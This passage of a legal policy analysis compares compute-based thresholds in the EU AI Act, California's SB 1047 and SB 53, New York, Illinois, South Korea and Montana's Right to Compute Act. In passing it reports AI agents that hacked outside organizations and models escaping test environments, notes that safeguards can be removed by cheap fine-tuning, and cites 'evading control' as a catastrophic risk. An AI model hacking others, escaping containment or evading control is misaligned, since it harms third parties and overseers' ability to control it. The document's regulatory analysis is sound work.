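### Modifying someone else's model

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others have built. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. This rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

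Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can serve as an example. Its training took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is about 1.27×10^25. Suppose a company continues training all 405 billion parameters on new text. Each token takes about 6 × 405×10^9 = 2.43×10^12 operations, so:

- 1 trillion tokens take 2.4×10^24 FLOP, or about 6 percent of the original total, and Meta remains the only provider.
- 5.2 trillion tokens take about 1.27×10^25 FLOP, which is the limit.
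- 6 trillion tokens take 1.5×10^25 FLOP, or about 38 percent, and the company becomes the provider of the modified model.

Reaching the limit would cost about $8.8 million in chip time at the prices Clark used. Because the original exceeds 10^25, the Commission would also presume that the modified model has high-impact capabilities. The company would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, but its technical documentation would need to cover only its own changes.

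If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3×10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. For a model as large as Llama, the fixed limit would correspond to about 1.4 trillion tokens, so a developer that keeps its training total secret can make the rule nearly four times stricter for its customers.

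The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls one-third a high threshold that spares most companies that fine-tune models. That is true, and a bank that adapts a chatbot to its own documents should not have to assess the risk of biological weapons. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the danger, because someone can train a model to ignore its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still call this a significant change in systemic risk, since one-third is only an indicator, but the modifier could not tell that from the threshold. The guidelines also do not explain whether the compute is added together when several companies modify a model one after another, each using slightly less than a third.

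### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts under powers the legislature has given it. This is much faster than passing a new law. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The Parliament and the governments then have three months to object, and they can extend this period by another three. An objection from either stops the change.

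The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the Act's text as of July 27, 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25, so the AI Omnibus did not change it. If the compute used for leading models has continued to grow fourfold a year, a threshold that keeps pace with them from December 2023 would be about 6×10^26 in December 2026.

Whether the Commission should raise the compute threshold depends on which aim of the Act it follows. The threshold has to rise if it is meant to track the most advanced models, but it has to fall as training methods improve if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability. The Act lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to amend the threshold but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Raising it fits the text better, because the Act defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission would then have to use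 designation to cover small models that are dangerous.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has assembled experts to advise on how to categorize models, and their views informed the July 2025 guidelines. In those guidelines, the Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and committed to looking for other criteria that small developers could easily apply. It may use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Benchmarks would show more directly whether a model meets the legal test, but every developer near the boundary would have to run them, and the Commission would have to replace them once most models scored well.

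### Enforcement from August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published a few days before these powers began, put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36.

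The Commission still prefers informal dialogue, but it has started using its new powers. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), in late August it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mostly companies it had no informal contact with. The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency. The Commission can fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer as well as for breaking the underlying rules. The requests give it a way to look for models that providers should have notified it about. New York City's regulator lacked a comparable tool for hiring software.

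### Models that stay inside the company

Article 3(63) excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* therefore describes the Act as covering only models placed on the EU market. That limit fits awkwardly with the notification requirement, because notice may be due before training starts, when no model is on the market. The Commission expects developers to notify it when they are training a model they intend to sell in the EU.

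The exclusion does not cover all internal use. Under the guidelines, a developer also places a model on the market by using it internally for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies should not assume in-house models are out of scope. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write the software behind its public chatbot might be covered, depending on how strictly a court interprets "essential".

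In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The definition partly settles this, because the Commission treats all later development of a model by its provider as part of the same model. A new version of a model already on sale is therefore probably covered even during testing, but the provider of an entirely new model could argue that the model was still in research and development.

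### The four test cases under the EU's scheme

The bank's logistic regression is not a general-purpose model, because it performs one task and took negligible compute to train. The Act's duties for such models therefore do not apply, but it remains uncertain whether the bank's program is an AI system under Article 3(1).

Training the model took 3×10^26 FLOP, thirty times the threshold of 10^25. On the cluster described earlier, the 87-day run would pass the threshold in less than three days. The developer would have to notify the Commission before the run began. A rebuttal would be difficult, but the developer could make one by showing that the leading models had become far more capable than its own.

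The distilled model took 10^24 FLOP to train, which is ten times the indicator for a general-purpose model and a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The computation used to train the large model does not count, but the computation used to generate its outputs counts if those outputs are private. If the large model has a trillion parameters, each token of output takes about 2×10^12 operations. Generating a trillion tokens would add 2×10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 3×10^24, well below 10^25. The distilled model's provider would have only the lighter duties unless the model matched the most advanced models or the Commission designated it.

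An operator that only rents out its 100,000 chips is not a provider, so the Act's rules for models impose no duties on it. A company that trains a systemic-risk model on those chips must protect the "physical infrastructure" as well as the model. It would probably have to obtain that protection through its rental contract, because the Act does not require the operator to supply it.

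## From SB 1047 to the state frontier laws, 2024 to 2026

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024, used the same threshold as Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would also have covered models that performed as well with less compute. The bill went well beyond the order's reporting requirement. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down and adopt a written safety plan. Companies therefore cared a great deal about which models the bill covered, and legislators rewrote the definition several times before the final votes in August.

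### The first version of SB 1047

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. It also covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability, so a developer could not escape the law by training a strong model to fail a single test.

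The performance clause was a response to gains in algorithmic efficiency. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the clause compared models with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. That standard would have stayed fixed while the compute needed to meet it fell. If the compute needed had halved each year, for example, the clause would have covered models trained with 2.5×10^25 operations by 2026. A model that met this definition would have stayed covered, whereas a model can drop out of the EU's systemic-risk class as its competitors improve.

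The bill also had a separate test of "hazardous capability". A model had one if it could enable any of these harms, and if they would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
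- other threats of comparable severity

A capability counted even if outside experts had to fine-tune the model to bring it out. Developers could avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination", meaning they could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. They could do this before training if the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe. Otherwise they had to take the precautions, train the model and then test it.

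The first draft used compute and performance to decide which models needed examination, and hazardous capability to decide which ones remained subject to the full duties. Heim and Koessler recommend much the same sequence. The second step was difficult because a developer had to rule out a hazardous capability, which is harder than demonstrating one, and certify that conclusion under penalty of perjury.

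### How the definition changed

Legislators removed both capability tests during June 2024. The table follows the definition through four versions of the bill.

| Version | Models covered | Fine-tuned copies | Hazardous capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 7 | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Derivatives of the original, regardless of compute | Yes |
| Amended, June 5 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Separate models above 25 percent of the original compute | Yes |
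| Committee amendments, June 18 | The same, but an agency could change 10^26 from 2027 | Covered models from 3×10^25 operations | No |
| Passed, August 29 | The same | Covered models from 3×10^25 operations and above $10 million | No |

The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced the similar-performance clause with a cost floor. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10^26 operations, and that computation had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Because the bill used market prices, a company could not avoid coverage by training on cheap chips of its own. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* notes that the change should reassure developers of smaller models, but reports that some supporters thought it weakened the bill's intent and longevity.

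The objection was sound. The law firm Foley (2024) described the bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, as roughly equivalent. By Clark's arithmetic, $100 million bought 1.44×10^26 operations in early 2024, so the cost threshold was already slightly harder to reach. At the rate of improvement that Heim and Koessler cite, the same money would buy ten times as many operations about seven years later. The bill also raised the dollar amount with inflation. Developers could therefore have trained larger and larger models without being covered, even if nobody amended the law.

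The bill dropped its hazardous capability test two weeks later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed removing the exemption for models that lacked such capabilities, which the June 5 text called a "limited duty exemption". Similar harms stayed in the bill under the name "critical harm", but they no longer determined which models the duties applied to. Every developer of a covered model had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and take precautions. The bill now used a numerical threshold to define its scope and a standard to define developers' duties, the combination that Kaplow's cost comparison favors.

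*Thoughts on SB 1047* objects that this raised the cost of complying with the bill without making anyone safer. The objection has some force, because the developer of a model clearly weaker than others already on sale would still have needed a full safety plan and audits. Few such models would have existed in 2024, but their number would have grown as training became cheaper, unless the cost floor excluded them.

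### Fine-tuning and the power to adjust the threshold

In the first draft of SB 1047, a modified copy of a model was always a "derivative", so a company could have spent hundreds of millions of dollars retraining someone else's model without becoming responsible for it. The June 5 version treated a copy as a separate model once its fine-tuning exceeded 25 percent of the original compute. That threshold and the EU's later one of one-third can both be hard to apply, because a company that downloads a model may not know how much compute went into it. The committee's fixed limit of 3×10^25 operations avoided this problem. It equals 30 percent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations and 3 percent for one trained with 10^27, so it would have become stricter, relative to the original, as models grew.

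In August, Wiener added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning that no agency could change. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, says the floor protected people who modify open models. The sponsor also made clear that a company had duties only if it spent the full $10 million on its own. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting the work to evade the limit.

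The $10 million floor seems to have introduced a drafting error. As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning took no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, which would be neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute, so the text did not cover one of the main ways to make a model more dangerous, though a court might have read the clause according to its evident purpose.

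The final bill also instructed the state's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year thereafter. The updated definition had to apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. This apparently let the agency lower the thresholds as small models became more dangerous, but it could not change the cost floors, and the Assembly committee stressed that only the legislature could. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the compute test could remove models from the bill's scope but never add any. If the agency had cut the threshold to 10^25 operations, a model that cost $20 million would still have been exempt.

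### Duties for computing clusters

SB 1047 also regulated the operators of large computing clusters. Its definition of a cluster hardly changed between February and August, and used the same thresholds as Biden's order for network speed and capacity (10^20 operations per second). Unlike the order, the bill did not require the machines to be in one data center.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for. The operator also had to keep these records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models. The first draft required operators to assess whether the customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The final bill changed this to "train", which better suited a rule about training clusters. It also required operators to recheck a customer's details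 each time the customer again used that much computing power, instead of every year, and dropped a duty to publish uniform prices.

These duties applied to American as well as foreign customers, unlike the federal proposal of January 2024. The bill did not specify a period for measuring a customer's use. A customer renting a tenth of a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second could reach 10^26 operations in about ten months at 40 percent utilization, and an operator that looked only at the size of each order would miss this. To apply the rule, operators would have had to add up each customer's use over time and estimate the market cost of that use.

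### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to deciding which models to regulate by their cost and the number of computations. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions.

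The two complaints call for different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, a law needs a lower threshold or a capability test. A law should instead regulate uses, as Colorado's does, if the danger depends on where a model is used. Regulating uses would not have helped much with the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because attackers do not disclose what they are using a model for.

Newsom's objection about small models is stronger, but it is partly an objection to amendments. The February draft would have covered a smaller model with general performance similar to a large one's. Legislators removed that clause to reassure small developers, whose models Newsom now thought the bill might wrongly leave out. But even the February draft would have missed a narrow biological model, because it compared models on general benchmarks.

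In the statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support "patently absurd" and noted that leading researchers had helped write it. Wiener pointed out that Newsom faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, and warned that AI companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable. Neither Wiener nor the bill's sponsors answered the point about smaller models. They could have replied that a compute threshold was only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler argue, and that missing some dangerous models is a poor reason to exempt all of them.

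In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued that Newsom had made the bill's duties sound heavier than they were, because they mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the bill, which would also have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A prohibition like that needs a better-fitting definition of the models it covers than a duty to publish does.

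### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which published Bommasani and colleagues' report in June 2025. The report sorts possible thresholds into four groups, based on the developer, the cost of development, the model itself and its impact.

| Basis | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Says little about the model |
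| Cost | Training compute | Tracks risk only roughly |
| Model | Results of capability tests | Arrives after training, and tests vary |
| Impact | Number of users | Arrives after release |

Bommasani and colleagues considered training compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but thought most laws should combine it with something else. The right combination depends on when a duty has to begin. A developer can wait until a model has users to start reporting incidents, but has to secure the weights before then. Combining compute with something else answers part of Newsom's criticism, because it keeps compute as an early signal without treating it as a measure of danger.

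### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more radical change that same month in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued that a law on frontier AI should apply to certain large developers, not to individual models. They suggested that it apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research and development reaches a set amount, for example $1 billion.

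Their case rests partly on how developers now improve models. A company may gain more from a new training method, or from letting a model compute for longer, than from a larger training run, so a count of training operations becomes a worse guide. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves. It may protect its weights poorly or use an unreleased model for its own research without adequate supervision, and neither problem is specific to one model on sale. Financial regulators likewise supervise a bank as a whole instead of approving each loan. A spending test would also exempt a small company that trained one large model.

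That last advantage is also the proposal's main weakness. A test of spending alone would miss small companies such as DeepSeek, and others that rely on distillation, however dangerous their models were. It would also cover a large company whose AI research posed little risk, such as one developing software for cars, unless the law also specified the kind of research. That would require defining frontier AI, which the entity test was supposed to avoid. Companies could also argue about what counts as AI spending, and might divide it among subsidiaries.

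Ball and Ramakrishnan are more persuasive about what duties should cover than about who should have them. A law can use a compute threshold to identify the companies and then regulate how each one operates, including how it handles its small and unreleased models. An early version of California's next bill came close to doing this.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Wiener's second bill, Senate Bill 53, mainly required companies to publish information. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on July 16, 2025 (*SB 53*, 2025) applied to any "large developer", defined as a person who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer's safety plan had to address its foundation models in general. If the developer left some out because they posed no material catastrophic risk, it had to explain how it decided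 that. The plan would therefore have had to address even a small model distilled from the developer's largest one, or the developer would have had to explain why it was left out.

The committee added a revenue test of $100 million so that the bill would not overburden small start-ups. The same version let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, within limits. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to propose a remedy to the legislature instead of adding them to the definition.

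By September, legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. *SB 53* (September 11, 2025), a second analysis, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that they raised the revenue test to $500 million and excluded all foundation models below the compute threshold. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine the scope.

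Excluding smaller models was probably the most important of these changes. Including them would have put little burden on the companies, which could have exempted harmless models by giving a reason. The legislature gave up a check on small, capable models from the companies best placed to make them, three months after the expert report advised against relying on compute alone.

### SB 53 as enacted

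Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has three connected definitions:

- A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
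- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model trained in two stages of 6×10^25 operations each is therefore a frontier model, which was uncertain under the federal draft of 2024. A model first trained with 9×10^25 operations can also cross the threshold after release if its developer keeps improving it. The definition does not mention compute used to generate training data, although the EU counts such compute if the data is private.

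The second definition protects companies that modify other people's models. A business that fine-tunes a frontier model with 10^23 operations is not a frontier developer, because it has not used more than 10^26 itself. This threshold is far more lenient than SB 1047's limit of 3×10^25 or the EU's one-third. It also allows a model to exceed 10^26 operations without having a frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2×10^25, the total is 1.1×10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself.

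All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments, and send summaries to the state about models they use internally.

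The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These capabilities help define what large developers must assess, but they do not determine which models the law covers. A model trained with only 5×10^25 operations is outside the law even if it has them.

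The revenue test is simple to check, and the affiliates clause stops a large company from avoiding it by training its models in a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to an AI laboratory's resources. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars and sells nothing has only the lighter duties, even if its model is the most capable in the world. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic tests of company size. SB 53 partly avoids their objection because its revenue test applies only to companies that train frontier models, which excludes a retailer that is just trying out AI.

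SB 53 does not address the objections in Newsom's veto message. It has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and still applies regardless of where people use a model. It even covers fewer specialized models, because a frontier model must now be general in its design and data, while SB 1047 covered any AI model above the thresholds. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law. SB 53 differs most from SB 1047 in the duties it imposes. It does not ban the release of risky models or require a shutdown mechanism, and a crude threshold is easier to defend when crossing it mainly means that a company must publish documents.

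### Yearly recommendations

California's Department of Technology has to review the three definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. It can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a new law to make them. This is slower than changing them by regulation, as SB 1047 provided for, or by delegated act, as in the EU.

As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law asks the department to consider the following:

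- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
- how complicated it is to determine who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three resemble the questions that Bommasani and colleagues ask about any threshold. A threshold based on operations or revenue meets these three more easily than one based on capability tests. None of the five concerns how well the threshold tracks danger, although the department must also assess recent scientific evidence.

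The purpose of updating the definition has also changed. SB 1047 would have required its agency to keep the definition aimed at models that posed a significant risk, which could have meant lowering the threshold. SB 53 requires its department to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which points toward raising the threshold. The EU's Article 51(3) leaves open whether to raise or lower it. SB 53's wording mostly settles that question, so California would need separate legislation to cover a dangerous ability that spreads to cheaper models.

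### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. That version, much like SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The heaviest duties fell on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

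Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendments replaced these tests with definitions modeled on California's. The act now uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The distillation test was the only one in these state laws meant to link a small model to the large model behind it. Its $5 million threshold was fairly high. At Clark's prices, that buys about 7×10^24 operations, so a company could have distilled a capable model for less and stayed outside the law. The test would also have been hard to enforce against a company that secretly distilled someone else's model. Lowering the threshold might have been better than dropping the test, at least for developers that distill their own models and know what they did.

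Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026 and also effective at the start of 2027. It covers the same models as the other state laws, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but places different duties on their developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

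### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires developers of high-performance AI systems to identify and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. The act left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 floating-point operations of cumulative training. To be covered under the decree, a system must also use the most advanced AI technology of its time and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

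The Korean law covers a model only if it is above the compute threshold, advanced enough and risky enough. A large but outdated model can therefore be exempt without any change to the threshold, which is a sensible way to deal with aging models. A dangerous model trained with less compute is also exempt, however advanced it is. In the EU, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to be in the systemic-risk class, but a model below that can still belong to it. The Korean government gave itself more flexibility to leave models out than to bring them in, and a developer above the threshold still has to judge whether its system meets the other two conditions.

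### Why the laws use the same number

The threshold in each of these laws can be traced back to Biden's order. Foley observed that SB 1047's figure mirrored the order's. SB 53 kept that figure after the order had been revoked, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. Because the legislators did not arrive at 10^26 independently, their agreement is weak evidence that it is the right number.

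States still had good reasons to copy the threshold. In Kaplow's terms, borrowing one greatly reduces the cost of writing a rule. A shared threshold is also easier to obey, since a developer can count its operations once and know whether it meets the threshold in several places. A state that chose 10^25 would have regulated more companies than its neighbors and given those companies' lobbyists an obvious complaint. SB 53 builds a preference for shared thresholds into its yearly reviews by directing the department to look at similar thresholds elsewhere.

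The threshold also helped supporters politically in 2024 and 2025, because they could promise that ordinary start-ups had nothing to fear. The Assembly committee described SB 1047 as covering models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That promise becomes less accurate as training gets cheaper, but a state that changes its threshold alone loses the benefit of uniformity, so each state has a reason to wait for the others or for Congress.

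### SB 53 and the four test cases

The bank's logistic regression is probably an AI model under SB 53, which uses the OECD's language about inference. But the regression is not a foundation model, and training it took almost no compute. The bank has no duties under the law even if its revenue is in the billions, because the revenue test applies only to frontier developers.

The general-purpose model took 3×10^26 operations to train, three times the threshold. Its developer became a frontier developer when it began the training run intending to use that much compute. If the developer's revenue was $400 million the previous year, it has to publish the short report and disclose incidents. If its revenue was $600 million, it also needs the full safety plan and the risk assessments, although the model is identical.

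The distilled model took 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, so the company that made it has no duties under SB 53. The result would probably be the same if the large model's developer had made the small one, since it would be training a new model rather than modifying the old one. The July 2025 draft would have required the large developer to include the small model in its safety plan or explain why it had not. New York's original distillation test would not have covered the small model because it cost too little. At Clark's prices the training cost about $700,000, and generating a trillion tokens of private training data with a trillion-parameter model would have brought the total to about $2 million.

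SB 1047 would have covered the operator of a cluster of 100,000 chips, because the cluster just reaches the bill's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The operator would have had to identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. SB 53 leaves out the duties for cluster operators, so this operator has no duties under it unless it trains a frontier model itself. The law relies on developers to report what they do with the chips.

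## Laws that protect computing resources, 2023 to 2026

Montana has used definitions of infrastructure to limit what governments may do to people who own computers, whereas most laws on computing define their subject in order to restrict it.

Montana began in 2023 by protecting digital-asset mining, in which computers do huge numbers of calculations to maintain a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin and earn coins for their owners. Mining had already caused local disputes. According to Fairbanks, in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*, a mine near Missoula caused noise and energy problems between 2017 and 2020. In 2021 the county restricted mines and data centers to industrial zones and required them to add new renewable power to the grid.

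The Montana Code Annotated's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* (2025) sets out the 2023 law's limits on cities and counties. They may not keep mining out of industrial zones, ban it at home except through existing noise ordinances, or impose requirements on a mining business that they do not also impose on data centers. A related section, *69-3-332. Digital asset mining ratemaking* (2023), forbids the state's utility regulator from setting unduly discriminatory electricity rates for miners. It defines a data center as a building or premises occupied mostly by computers, telecommunications equipment and supporting machinery. The definition depends on how the owner uses the space, not on the speed of the machines.

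The first of these limits still allows a county to impose a strict noise rule on mines if it imposes the same rule on data centers.

### Two definitions in one act

In 2025 Montana's legislature extended protection to computing in general by passing Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier backed pro-cryptocurrency laws. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes it as the first such law in any state. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) contains two definitions, one much broader than the other.

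| | "Artificial intelligence system" | "Computational resources" |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs | Tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure that facilitate any form of computation, or the storage or use of data |
| Technique | Must be "machine learning-based" | Any, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form" |
| Chips without a model | Not covered | Covered |
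| Purpose in the act | Helps identify operators who need a risk policy | Identifies what governments may not freely restrict |

The first definition is close to the OECD's, with machine learning added. The second, of computational resources, has almost no limit. It covers chips, sensors, networks, algorithms and every AI system. Read literally, it also covers non-electronic tools such as slide rules and filing cabinets.

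A definition this broad does much less harm in a law that restrains governments than in one that imposes duties on owners. There it would be a serious defect, because even people who owned only a filing cabinet would have to find out what their duties were. Owners do not have to do anything to comply with a law that restrains governments, and they need the definition only when a government restricts them. The broad definition also meant that the drafters did not have to predict which technology a future government might want to restrict. Its disadvantages fall on governments, which may have to justify ordinary rules that happen to affect computers, and on residents who wanted those rules.

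The act also places one duty on private operators, which covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. Operators need to know before an inspection or an accident whether the duty applies to them, so the legislature needed a narrower term for this duty.

### What a government has to show

The act applies to any law, ordinance, permit, test or similar measure by which the state or a local government restricts the common or intended use of computational resources. If the measure limits people's ability to privately own or use these resources for lawful purposes, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This kind of test, called strict scrutiny, is one that US courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights such as free speech, and governments often fail it.

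A compelling interest, under the act, is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act lists four examples and allows others:

- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
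- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centers

A common-law nuisance is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with a right shared by the public. Constant noise and polluted water are typical examples. Higher electricity bills probably do not count as a nuisance, so a county worried about power prices would have to argue for an interest that the act does not list.

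Even a government with a compelling interest must choose a "narrowly tailored" measure, meaning one that does not restrict much more than the interest requires. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the government also needs evidence. An over-inclusive definition, ordinarily a drafting fault, can therefore make a rule that restricts computing invalid, whereas a broad definition helps a law that protects computing.

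The act describes restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this to mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the owner must first prove that it does. The second reading would make the act much weaker. The phrase "lawful purposes" is circular, because a government could prohibit an activity and then argue that its purpose was no longer lawful. A court would probably reject that argument, because it could be used to justify any ban.

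Montana's legislators could repeal the act or exempt a later law from its test, because one legislature cannot bind the next through an ordinary statute. They declared that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression already include a right to compute, but the courts decide what the constitution means. The act therefore matters most for cities, counties and state agencies, and it has no effect on federal law.

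### How the operator's duty shrank

Legislators kept the same definition of computational resources from the first draft, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), to the final act, but they changed the operator's duty and several of the terms around it.

| | First draft | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI that triggers the duty | Any AI system controlling critical infrastructure | Only "critical artificial intelligence" |
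| Operator's duty | Be able to return to human control; test a fallback plan and review it every year | Write a reasonable risk policy after deployment |
| Acceptable government interest | Public health or safety | Protecting the public |
| Fees among the government actions listed | Yes | No |

The last two changes help governments. A county can now claim an interest in preventing financial harm, for example, and may be freer to charge data centers for water or roads. A fee might still count if the county makes it a condition of a permit, because conditions stayed on the list.

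The first two changes help operators and leave little of the original duty. The operator must consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The act also names an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A plan written under federal requirements is enough by itself. The operator no longer has to be able to switch the AI off, and the act sets no penalty for having no policy.

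The act defines "critical artificial intelligence" as a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". It excludes systems intended for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, for improving finished human work, or for detecting patterns in decisions. It also excludes a list of ordinary software, including calculators, spreadsheets, firewalls and search engines. Chatbots that provide information are exempt if their terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

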